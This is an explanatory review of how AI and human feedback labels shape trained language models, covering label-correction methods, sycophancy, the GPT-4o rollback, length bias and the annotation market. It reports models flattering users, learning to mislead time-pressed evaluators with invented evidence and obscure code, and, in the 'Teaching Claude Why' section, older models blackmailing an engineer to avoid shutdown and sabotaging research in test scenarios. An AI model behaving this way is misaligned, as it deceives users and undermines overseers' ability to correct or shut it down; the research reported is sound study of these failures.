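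The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data and on the Reddit summaries. They ran it on a random quarter of each dataset and then used the final reward model to label the rest. In total, it used human labels for 6% of the dialogue pairs (about 9,700) and 7% of the summary pairs (about 6,500). Accuracy on new dialogue pairs rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% for the final reward model, and accuracy on summaries rose from 78.8% to 88.0%.

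This gain depended on the human labels. In a separate test starting from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy on dialogue only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while five rounds with them raised it to 87.7%.

Xu and colleagues then used DPO to train language models on the different sets of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each trained model's answers against the starting model's on about 4,000 prompts per dataset. The table shows how often Claude preferred the trained model. The researchers used the "edited" human labels as their standard for full human annotation.

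| Labels used for training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o labels with 6–7% human labels, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% human labels on suspect pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, edited | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as originally recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |

On summaries, GPT-4o's labels worked about as well as the original human labels, which agrees with the earlier result from Google. On dialogue, the AI labels produced no improvement over the starting model, but the original human labels produced almost none. The poor result for dialogue may have as much to do with the dataset or the training method as with the AI labels. With 4,000 prompts, chance could move each figure by a point or two.

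### Why the result says little about new annotators

Xu and colleagues claim that their method matches full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human labels. However, whenever the method called for a human label, they looked up the existing one instead of asking someone new. They had also edited the existing labels beforehand.

The researchers first trained a reward model on all the original human labels. Wherever the model gave the rejected answer the higher score, they reversed the annotator's label. This changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They then used the edited labels as the human corrections, the full human baseline and the ground truth for all the experiments.

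After this editing, every "human" label in the training data agreed with the reward model. The method therefore recovered a standard that a model had made consistent, without slips, changes of mind or differences between annotators. Another reward model can probably learn such a standard from far fewer examples than it would need for the preferences of a real group of people.

A rough calculation shows how much the editing could affect accuracy. The best reward model for dialogue, which the researchers trained after relabeling the full dataset, matched 91.8% of the ground-truth labels. If the editing had reversed a quarter of the test labels too, and the reward model's errors were unrelated to those reversals, it would match the original labels at this rate:

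0.918 × 0.75 + 0.082 × 0.25 = 0.71

An accuracy of 71% would be much less impressive, though it might be close to the maximum possible with such inconsistent labels.

The researchers edited labels because public preference data contains many mistakes, which are likely to be concentrated in the pairs their method sends to people. Training on the edited labels also raised the win rate for dialogue from 51.0% to 55.7%, which suggests that the editing removed more errors than it introduced. But a model judged those answers, and it may have favored some of the same traits as the reward model. Some of the original labels that were reversed could also have been sincere minority preferences.

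The win rates are good evidence that the method can clean an existing dataset, since the resulting models beat those trained on either version of the human labels. But a developer can't infer from them how many new labels to buy. Real annotators would spend much of their time on close calls, where people often change their minds. If their corrections were less consistent, the method might need many more than 6% of the labels, or several people for each suspect pair.

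### Correcting an average with an audit

RLTHF picks pairs for people because they look suspicious, so their labels do not show how often the AI is wrong overall or in which direction. A random sample can. The developer has people label a few hundred randomly chosen pairs, compares their labels with the AI's, and adjusts the AI's average by the average difference:

corrected average = average AI label + average of (human label − AI label) on audited pairs

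*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of correction to survey sampling, where statisticians have long combined easily obtained information about many cases with accurate measurements of a few. Its modern form in machine learning is called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a company wants to know how often people would prefer a short answer, A, to a detailed one, B. An AI labels 10,000 pairs of answers and favors A in 70% of them. People and the AI then both label another 400 pairs drawn at random from the same source, and they disagree on 80. In 58 of these the AI favors A and the person favors B, and in the other 22 the reverse is true. People therefore favor A in 36 fewer pairs than the AI does, which is 9% of the 400, so the corrected estimate is 70% − 9% = 61%.

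The uncertainty has two parts, one from the AI labels and one from the audit:

standard error² = variance of AI labels / 10,000 + variance of differences / 400

The variance of the AI labels is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Each difference is 1, 0 or −1, so its square is 1 when the person and the AI disagree and 0 when they agree. The average square is therefore 0.20, and the variance is 0.20 − 0.09² = 0.192. This gives:

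standard error = √(0.21 / 10,000 + 0.192 / 400) = 0.022

The corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the company used only the 400 human labels, the standard error would be √(0.61 × 0.39 / 400), or about 2.4 points. The 10,000 AI labels improved the estimate only as much as 75 more human labels would have. A million AI labels would raise that number to about 95, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the audit. Without the correction, the AI's average would look precise, with a standard error below half a point, but it would be 9 points too high.

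The correction helps much more when the AI and people rarely disagree. Suppose they disagree on 5% of the audited pairs, with the AI favoring A in 16 of these and people favoring A in 4. The average difference between their labels is then 3 percentage points.

| | 20% disagreement | 5% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI average | 70% | 70% |
| Corrected rate | 61% | 67% |
| Standard error after correction | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |
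| Standard error from 400 human labels alone | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Human labels needed for the same precision without AI | 475 | about 1,540 |

Disagreement between AI and human labels is unlikely to be as low as 5% for ordinary preference labels, because people disagree with each other more often than that. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. At that rate, if every pair were equally contested, even an AI that always predicted the more popular answer would disagree with a single person's label about 17% of the time. Disagreement could be closer to 5% if the questions had clear answers, or if the audit compared the AI's label with the majority of several human labels for each pair.

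The AI labels in Google's experiment disagreed with human ones on 22% of summary pairs, 28% of harmless dialogue pairs and 31% of helpful dialogue pairs. When people favor each answer about half the time, the simple correction formula gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only if disagreement is below about 25%. The formula would therefore have given a less precise estimate than human labels alone for the two dialogue tasks.

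One remedy is to give the AI labels less weight, an idea that Xia and colleagues take from a later version of prediction-powered inference. The formula becomes:

weighted average = w × average AI label + average of (human label − w × AI label) on audited pairs

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the AI labels. In the example with 20% disagreement, if the AI also favored A in 70% of the audited pairs, the best weight is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error from 2.2 to 2.0 points.

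How much an audit can save also depends on the judge's ability. *ABC-Align* (2026) cites a proof that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction can cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels there are. This limit may apply when a model grades its own answers or those of a stronger model. The example with 5% disagreement saves more than half, so its judge would have to be more accurate than the model it was judging.

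### Training with the correction

A corrected average does not say which labels are wrong. The company knows that people favor the short answer 61% of the time, but it still has 10,000 AI labels that favor it 70% of the time. To use the audit in training, Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = average loss on AI labels − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on audited pairs

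Where the person and the AI agree, the two losses in the parentheses are equal, so the pair changes nothing. Where they disagree, the correction pushes the model away from the AI's choice and toward the person's. If the AI tends to favor short answers over more accurate ones, many of the disagreements will push in the same direction, and the model can learn to correct for this bias in unaudited pairs.

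The audited pairs may come from an existing dataset whose answers another model wrote. Xia and colleagues then give more weight to pairs that the model that wrote the AI-labeled answers would have been likely to produce. If it was twice as likely as the other model to write each of the two answers, the pair gets a weight of four. These weights can become very uneven when the two models write differently, so that a few pairs dominate the correction.

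In experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, Xia and colleagues report that their method did better than simply mixing human and AI labels, and nearly as well as training on all the available clean labels. Where human labels were unavailable, they used a model's labels instead, so some of these tests show only that the method can recover another model's preferences. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applied a similar correction to image generators. The resulting models were competitive with ones trained entirely on human labels, though they used substantially fewer of those labels. The gains over uncorrected AI labels were largest when the AI's preferences differed most from people's.

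Neither result means a small audit will find every fault. Suppose the AI overlooks a dangerous drug interaction that comes up in one of every 500 pairs. The chance that a random audit of 400 pairs contains no such case is 0.998⁴⁰⁰, or about 45%. Even if one or two appear, they may have little influence on the average. A developer worried about rare but serious mistakes would have to audit medical pairs more heavily and adjust the sampling weights to match.

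The correction also assumes that the auditors are right. If they skip the last paragraph of long answers, the correction will make the AI's labels more like those of people who skip it. A company that hires crowdworkers for the audit may find little to correct, since model judges sometimes agree with crowdworkers more than with experts. Pharmacists could find much more to correct, such as medical errors that the AI overlooked.

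## How errors in feedback show up in the trained model

Labeling errors affect users only if the trained model learns them. When it does, the remedy depends on the cause. An annotator who ran out of time or overlooked a false claim made an error of labor, which a search tool or a fact-checking model might have prevented. An annotator who read both answers carefully and still preferred the flattering one made an error of judgment, at least by the developer's standard, and would probably make the same choice with more time. Both annotators record the same label, so researchers have to infer the cause from other evidence.

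### Agreement with the user

Chatbots tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five chatbots and looked for its source in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker data. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A regression estimated how each feature affected annotators' choices, with the others held constant. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the strongest effect, but truthfulness also made an answer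 more likely to be preferred.

The researchers then compared flattering answers with truthful ones. They collected 266 misconceptions, had a model write 4,096 answers agreeing with each one, and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored this answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. This may be partly because the plain correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

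Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The misconceptions were someone else's, so the crowdworkers were not being flattered, and they could not look anything up. Their errors therefore look more like failures of labor than of judgment. The HH-RLHF labels are harder to interpret. An annotator may have chosen an agreeable answer because they liked agreement or because they also believed the false claim.

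During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's opinion of a text and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so that training cannot have been the only cause.

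### How a slight bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes this habit worse. In the simplest case, all the answers that agree with a user's false claim get one score from the reward model and all the corrections get another. If training fully optimizes the score minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, then:

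odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(gap / β)

The gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and β is the strength of the penalty. If annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. If the starting model agrees with false claims 30% of the time, the trained model agrees 76% of the time when β is 0.1 and 96% of the time when β is 0.05. So a bias that would be hard to notice in the labels can dominate the model's behavior.

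A reward model can score corrections above agreement on average even when annotators prefer agreement in most pairs, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose annotators favor the answer that agrees with the user by 60 to 40 in nine pairs, and the correction by 99 to 1 in a tenth. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits these choices, corrections get the higher average score.

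To see how common the problem is, the researchers took a set of questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score than the correcting ones on 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement with the user on those questions and reduced it on the others.

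This experiment starts with reward models that were already trained, so it cannot show why annotators made the choices used to train them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may favor an answer that feels supportive even when they know it is wrong, which would be a fault of judgment, or may share the user's mistake, which would usually be a fault of labor. They conjecture that flattery is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but do not test this. A developer could separate the two causes by telling some annotators the correct answer before they choose. Any remaining preference for agreement would come from their judgment.

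### When agreement is appropriate

Counting all agreeable answers overstates the problem, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a model assess whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it, across three preference datasets. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

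| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where the user was right. This counts against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people like being agreed with. But a reward model could still learn from cases where agreement was appropriate to favor it in general.

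The last row is more worrying. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred answers that endorsed invalid claims about morals and relationships, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that didn't. Looking up a fact would rarely settle such cases, so the difference probably lies in judgment. Arena voters are ordinary users choosing the answer they like, whereas Community Alignment's annotators took part in a study of people's values and may have taken a more detached view. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the difference may not come only from the annotators' roles. In addition, a model judged which moral claims were invalid, and others could disagree with its judgments.

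AI labels can have the same fault as human feedback, although Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human feedback with written rules or supervision by models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from a model judge, using rubrics that either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. They had chosen values likely to make the judge favor agreement. Rubrics that emphasized these values led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played them down. The judge was applying its rubric, so the fault lay in the standard and not in how carefully anyone had checked the answers.

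Some sycophancy arises after training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without any new feedback.

### Wrong answers that convince people

A model can also learn to make its mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

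The researchers trained two models for the reading task, one with a reward model specific to the task and one with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They compared how well evaluators judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
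| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On reading tasks, the models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. On programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read, and faulty programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

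The evaluators failed at the labor of checking answers. They were looking for a correct answer, were paid more for finding it, and spent at least as long on the later answers as on the earlier ones. Other people had already established the correct answers to the reading questions without a time limit. But the experiment does not show that rushed labels caused the models' behavior. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgments people made without a time limit, and the programming reward used the two easiest tests in the dataset and no human labels.

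*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on the cause more generally. The researchers examined the code for the reading task and found that the training process had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model could rarely learn to be right. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could only reward an argument for sounding good. The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full passage either. The critics answer that those judges had other help.

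Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not rerun the other two setups or the tests with people. The original error rates still show that persuasive wrong answers can mislead capable people who have only a few minutes. Those rates only weakly support the claim that ordinary training produces such answers, because the training setup for the reading task had withheld the evidence, and neither the annotators' labor nor their judgment was clearly at fault.

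### The GPT-4o rollback

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

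The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than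 the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was unlikely to correct errors in the training signal because it relied on similar evidence: users' clicks, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. If people reward flattery in training data, they are likely to reward it in a trial too. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without removing the error it shared with the training data.

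The fault seems to have been mainly in judgment. Many users probably did like the answers they approved, although some may have believed false reassurance that a fact-check would have exposed. We can't separate these cases using OpenAI's account, which includes no analysis of individual clicks and no results from removing one change at a time. The company also had to judge how much weight to give a pleasant reply against a user's longer-term interests. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

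OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let testers' concerns block a release even when the metrics look good. A model can do much of the testing, but only after someone has recognized the fault and defined it. The testers who sensed that something was off had begun to identify the fault.

### Longer answers

In the ibuprofen example, an annotator who chooses answer B for its accuracy also chooses the longer answer. The label does not record the reason for the choice. A reward model can fit the label by rewarding accuracy, length or both, and length is much easier to detect.

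Average lengths are weak evidence of whether judges favor longer answers. In the data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares answers to the same medical question ranked by the same model judge, and accounts for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, and about 3 places higher in some longer conversations. But the longer answers may have contained more useful information.

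In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) controlled for content by having a language model pad an answer without intentionally changing its substance, then rewrite the padded version to be concise. They compared the two rewrites so that side effects of rewriting would not count as effects of length. They did the same for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature.

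Reward models and model judges favored the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked the features on average. Model judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

This suggests that a fault can arise between the labels and the reward model, even if annotators did both the labor and the judging well. Good answers in the training data may often be longer or better organized, and the reward model learns to use length and formatting as a shortcut. For example, when only one answer in a training pair used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. However, the rewritten pairs were judged by different people from those who had labeled the training data, so some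 of the original annotators may have used the same shortcut themselves. Without collecting new human preferences for training, Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% by adding pairs in which the padded or otherwise exaggerated answer counted as worse.

A simple penalty on length can do harm. *One Bias After Another* (2026) points out that people prefer longer answers partly because they contain more information, and that attempts to remove this preference often overcorrect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted points for every 100 tokens. Answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. Dropping caveats may have been an easy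 way to shorten answers.

Scores on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always show whether a bias was removed or replaced with another. A developer has to examine the newly trained model's own answers and track several qualities at once. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published remedies and found none reported with enough evidence to show that a bias had gone away.

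### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

If a label is ambiguous because it omits the reason for a choice, a developer might train the model on reasons too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attempt at Anthropic. In tests with fictional scenarios, older Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers concluded that earlier safety training had left a gap, because it consisted mostly of ordinary chat and barely covered cases like those in the tests, where the model acted on its own with software tools. Annotators had therefore not necessarily missed anything or chosen badly.

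The researchers first tried training on similar cases. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which the model had a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal, and trained it on about 10,000 responses that did not take it. This reduced misbehavior on the tests from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think about ethics, honesty or human oversight, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses, the model acted similarly but explained its values more often. Training on them reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

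In another dataset, a user faced the dilemma instead of the model. Breaking a rule or evading oversight would help the user reach a reasonable goal, and the user asked the model for advice. The model gave a considered answer based on its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the tests as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. It also produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehavior, whereas training on test-like scenarios had not improved results on such audits.

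The researchers also trained models on generated texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Few of these documents resembled the tests, but a large, carefully built set reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The drop from 15% to 3% is the most direct evidence that reasons help, because the scenarios were of the same kind and the model behaved acceptably in both sets of responses. But the added instruction could have changed the responses in other ways, such as making them more open about uncertainty or more willing to defer to people. The researchers also did not train a model on preference labels for the same cases, so the comparison is only between two sets of example responses. They did try using their existing reward model to select responses, and it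 worked even worse than the filter that led to 15%. They think this reward model was poor at evaluating behavior in such situations, so the result is weak evidence of what good labels could achieve.

Several other explanations fit some of the results:

- The quality of the writing may matter. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. That step could have improved the reasons, the advice itself or both.
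- Variety may help a model apply what it learned elsewhere. Adding descriptions of unused tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training also reduced misbehavior faster, without adding explanations.
- Stories may change what a model expects an AI to do. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had another name, perhaps because it fell back on the AIs of science fiction.
- The format may matter. Models recalled the constitution better from documents than from the same information in question-and-answer form.

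The audit result also suggests that reasons alone are not enough. The larger set of test-like scenarios also contained explanations, but the model trained on it did worse on the audit than the one trained on advice. The advice may have worked better because it presented the same principles in a wider range of situations.

A fairer test would train four models using the same scenarios and actions. The first would learn from the actions alone, the second from the actions with sound reasons, the third from the actions with irrelevant text of the same length, and the fourth from preference pairs in which annotators had chosen those actions over worse ones. If reasons convey judgment better than labels do, the second model should do best on audits unlike any of the training scenarios.

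## How researchers and companies divide the work

Most teams can't afford to train several models to find out who should label their data. They choose annotators in advance, within a budget, and rarely learn how another choice would have changed the result. Their choices and the amounts they pay show which work they believe needs a person.

### How research teams choose annotators

For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers in November and December 2025. All ten worked in North America and had labeled data themselves. Nine had also managed annotation projects, and five worked on legal material. The paper's examples include trial transcripts and websites' terms of service rather than pairs of chatbot answers, so they are only indirectly relevant to preference labels.

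Every interviewee had struggled to choose between experts, crowdworkers and AI. Seven said that cost or time kept them from regularly using experts, whom they saw as the gold standard. Three had to work out whether a task needed a human perspective. Two had noticed that AI made fewer errors than people, but that its errors were harder to explain. A manager who understands a mistake can correct the instructions, so people may still be the better choice for a task where AI makes fewer errors.

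Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of bad labels. The annotator may not have followed the instructions, the instructions may be too vague, the item may lack necessary information, or the answer may depend on personal values. The fifth source is the annotator's identity. If a project is meant to record what people prefer, a label from an AI is the wrong kind, regardless of its content. This argument is more convincing when annotators have authority than when their labels are only evidence of people's opinions.

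The interviewees also felt pressure to report high agreement, though several doubted that agreement meant the labels were right. One was studying gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, and her team labeled whole exchanges instead of single sentences because annotators would agree more often. As a result, a remark that a lawyer repeated three times counted only once, although repetition may affect listeners. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would also count the remark only once.

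### What published papers leave out

Readers can rarely reconstruct such decisions from a published paper. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 natural language processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. About 13% of the tasks were comparisons or preference judgments.

They count annotators' expertise as reported for 86.5% of tasks, but this includes 1,061 tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge. The papers gave the annotators' level of expertise for 78% of the other 1,606. They gave some information about pay for 56% of all tasks, including statements that annotators were unpaid, but a specific rate for only 28%.

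| Share of annotation tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers did the labeling | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Another specified group did it, such as students or experts | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| Annotators had specialized knowledge | 19.2% | 37.2% |
| The task needed no special knowledge | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| No information about pay | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| No usable guidelines available | 79.9% | 60.2% |

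The figures for pay are more reliable than those for expertise. In a check on 41 other papers, the model matched the researchers' agreed classification 81% of the time for pay but 53% for expertise. Two people reading the same papers agreed on expertise 52% of the time, so the papers' descriptions were often unclear. Because the researchers searched for papers that mentioned annotation prominently, reporting may be worse in other papers.

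When details are missing, others can't separate judgment from labor later. Anyone testing whether a model could have supplied the labels in an old dataset needs the instructions the annotators received. Adequate guidelines were available for only 34% of the tasks in these papers. Without them, a model's failure to match the labels could mean that people contributed judgment, or just that they had read a rule the model wasn't given.

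Information about the annotators matters for the same reason. Jha could compare experts with crowdworkers because MultiPref records which group supplied each label. If a dataset records only that three people labeled each medical answer, readers can't tell whether a model that matches those labels has reproduced pharmacists' knowledge or crowdworkers' taste for confident prose. Pay and time limits can help explain careless labels, and having the same person label an item again can reveal unstable choices. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 language-processing papers in which only 56 reported such a repeat test.

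Authors gave fewer details about human evaluation of a model's output than about human work on building datasets. That is unfortunate, because researchers often use human evaluations to judge whether a model trained on AI labels is as good as one trained on human labels. Reporting was already improving before the field's main association introduced a checklist in 2022, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump afterward.

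### The market for expert annotators

AI developers buy much of their expert feedback through companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing. According to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors can earn hundreds of dollars an hour this way. Pay reaches $1,000 an hour for some workers, according to the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, claims about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

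Many of these professionals now do more than choose between two answers. On a typical project, a professional writes a request that current models handle badly, an ideal answer to it, and a rubric for grading other answers. Other contractors review the rubrics or use them to grade chatbots. Some write out each step toward the ideal answer in the form of a chatbot's reasoning. Writing the rubric, which Advisor Perspectives compares to designing the bar exam, takes judgment, while grading with it is mostly labor.

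Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, makes a similar case for rubrics in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, where he discusses why AI companies need them more than raw text and why Mercor pays poets $150 an hour. Mercor sells rubrics, so Foody has a commercial interest in this argument. The company also runs a benchmark covering medicine, law, consulting and investment banking, and Fortune (2026) reports that its contractors help create the tasks and rubrics. A high score on the benchmark shows that a model meets the kind of criteria Mercor sells, but not that buying more of them would improve a model.

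Hiring a professional doesn't guarantee that the work uses their expertise. Fortune describes a Mercor contractor with a background in news and social media marketing who transcribed what happened in videos and rated the quality of AI-generated videos. She may have used her experience to rate the videos, but much of the transcription was probably labor rather than judgment.

High pay shows that a buyer expects the work to be useful, but it also reflects what a lawyer or doctor could earn elsewhere. A task that costs ten times as much therefore need not improve a model ten times as much. Developers have better evidence of the work's value because, people in the industry say, they order a batch of data, see how it affects the model, and then extend, change or cancel the order. A repeat order is therefore a better sign of value than a first one. Outsiders don't see the test results or learn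 why an order was canceled. A developer might cancel because the data didn't help, because it had enough, or because another supplier was cheaper.

Some developers buy only tasks that their models fail, which should direct spending toward evidence the models lack. But this evidence can soon lose its value. A contractor with a master's degree in linguistics had steady work writing rubrics for a year, then found late in 2025 that models could find the right papers even on obscure languages. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at most, and the project ended. Finding the relevant research had apparently changed from judgment to labor. Longreads quotes a prediction that the same will happen in other fields, with each job lasting only until models can imitate it.

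### What happened to simpler work

Simpler labeling pays much less than expert work. In *New Report by AFP*, Casilli quotes the news agency's comparison of two Scale AI subsidiaries. Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in fields such as biology, while Remotasks paid around one US cent for tasks that could take hours.

In at least one large project, pay also fell. Mercor employed about 5,000 people at the peak of a project for Meta, paying them $21 an hour to tag the contents of videos. It ended the project in November 2025, earlier than workers had expected, and invited them to a nearly identical one at $16 an hour, a 24% cut. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that the offer cited steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours. Mercor was still recruiting people to do the tagging, so a model had not replaced them. The cut may reflect how badly workers needed the job more than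 what AI could do.

The clearest decline is in research papers, where crowdworkers' share of annotation tasks fell by almost half between the two periods. The number of crowdsourced tasks in the sample still rose, from 358 to 476, but other kinds of annotation grew faster. Most of the tasks not given to crowdworkers went to other people, such as students and hired experts. The survey counted only human annotation, so it can't show how many tasks researchers gave to AI instead.

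If a company stopped buying simple labels, a model might have replaced the annotators. The change would show that the company found AI labels good enough for the price, but not that a model trained on them behaved the same as one trained on human labels.

### Deadlines and changing instructions

Companies may hire people for their judgment and then give them little chance to use it. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a newspaper report about a worker who rated Google's AI products through a contractor, GlobalLogic. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and some contained distressing material that nobody had warned her about. Ten minutes may be enough to compare two short replies about ibuprofen, but not to check every claim in a long medical answer.

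Experts on better-paid projects describe similar pressure. A journalist interviewed more than 30 data workers, and nearly all of those at Mercor said that requirements grew while time limits and pay shrank. One retail specialist wrote tasks that a model would fail, and her time limit for each fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to write a question they couldn't answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. As a result, the buyer was paying for an expert's knowledge of where models fail but was getting, in part, a chatbot's guess.

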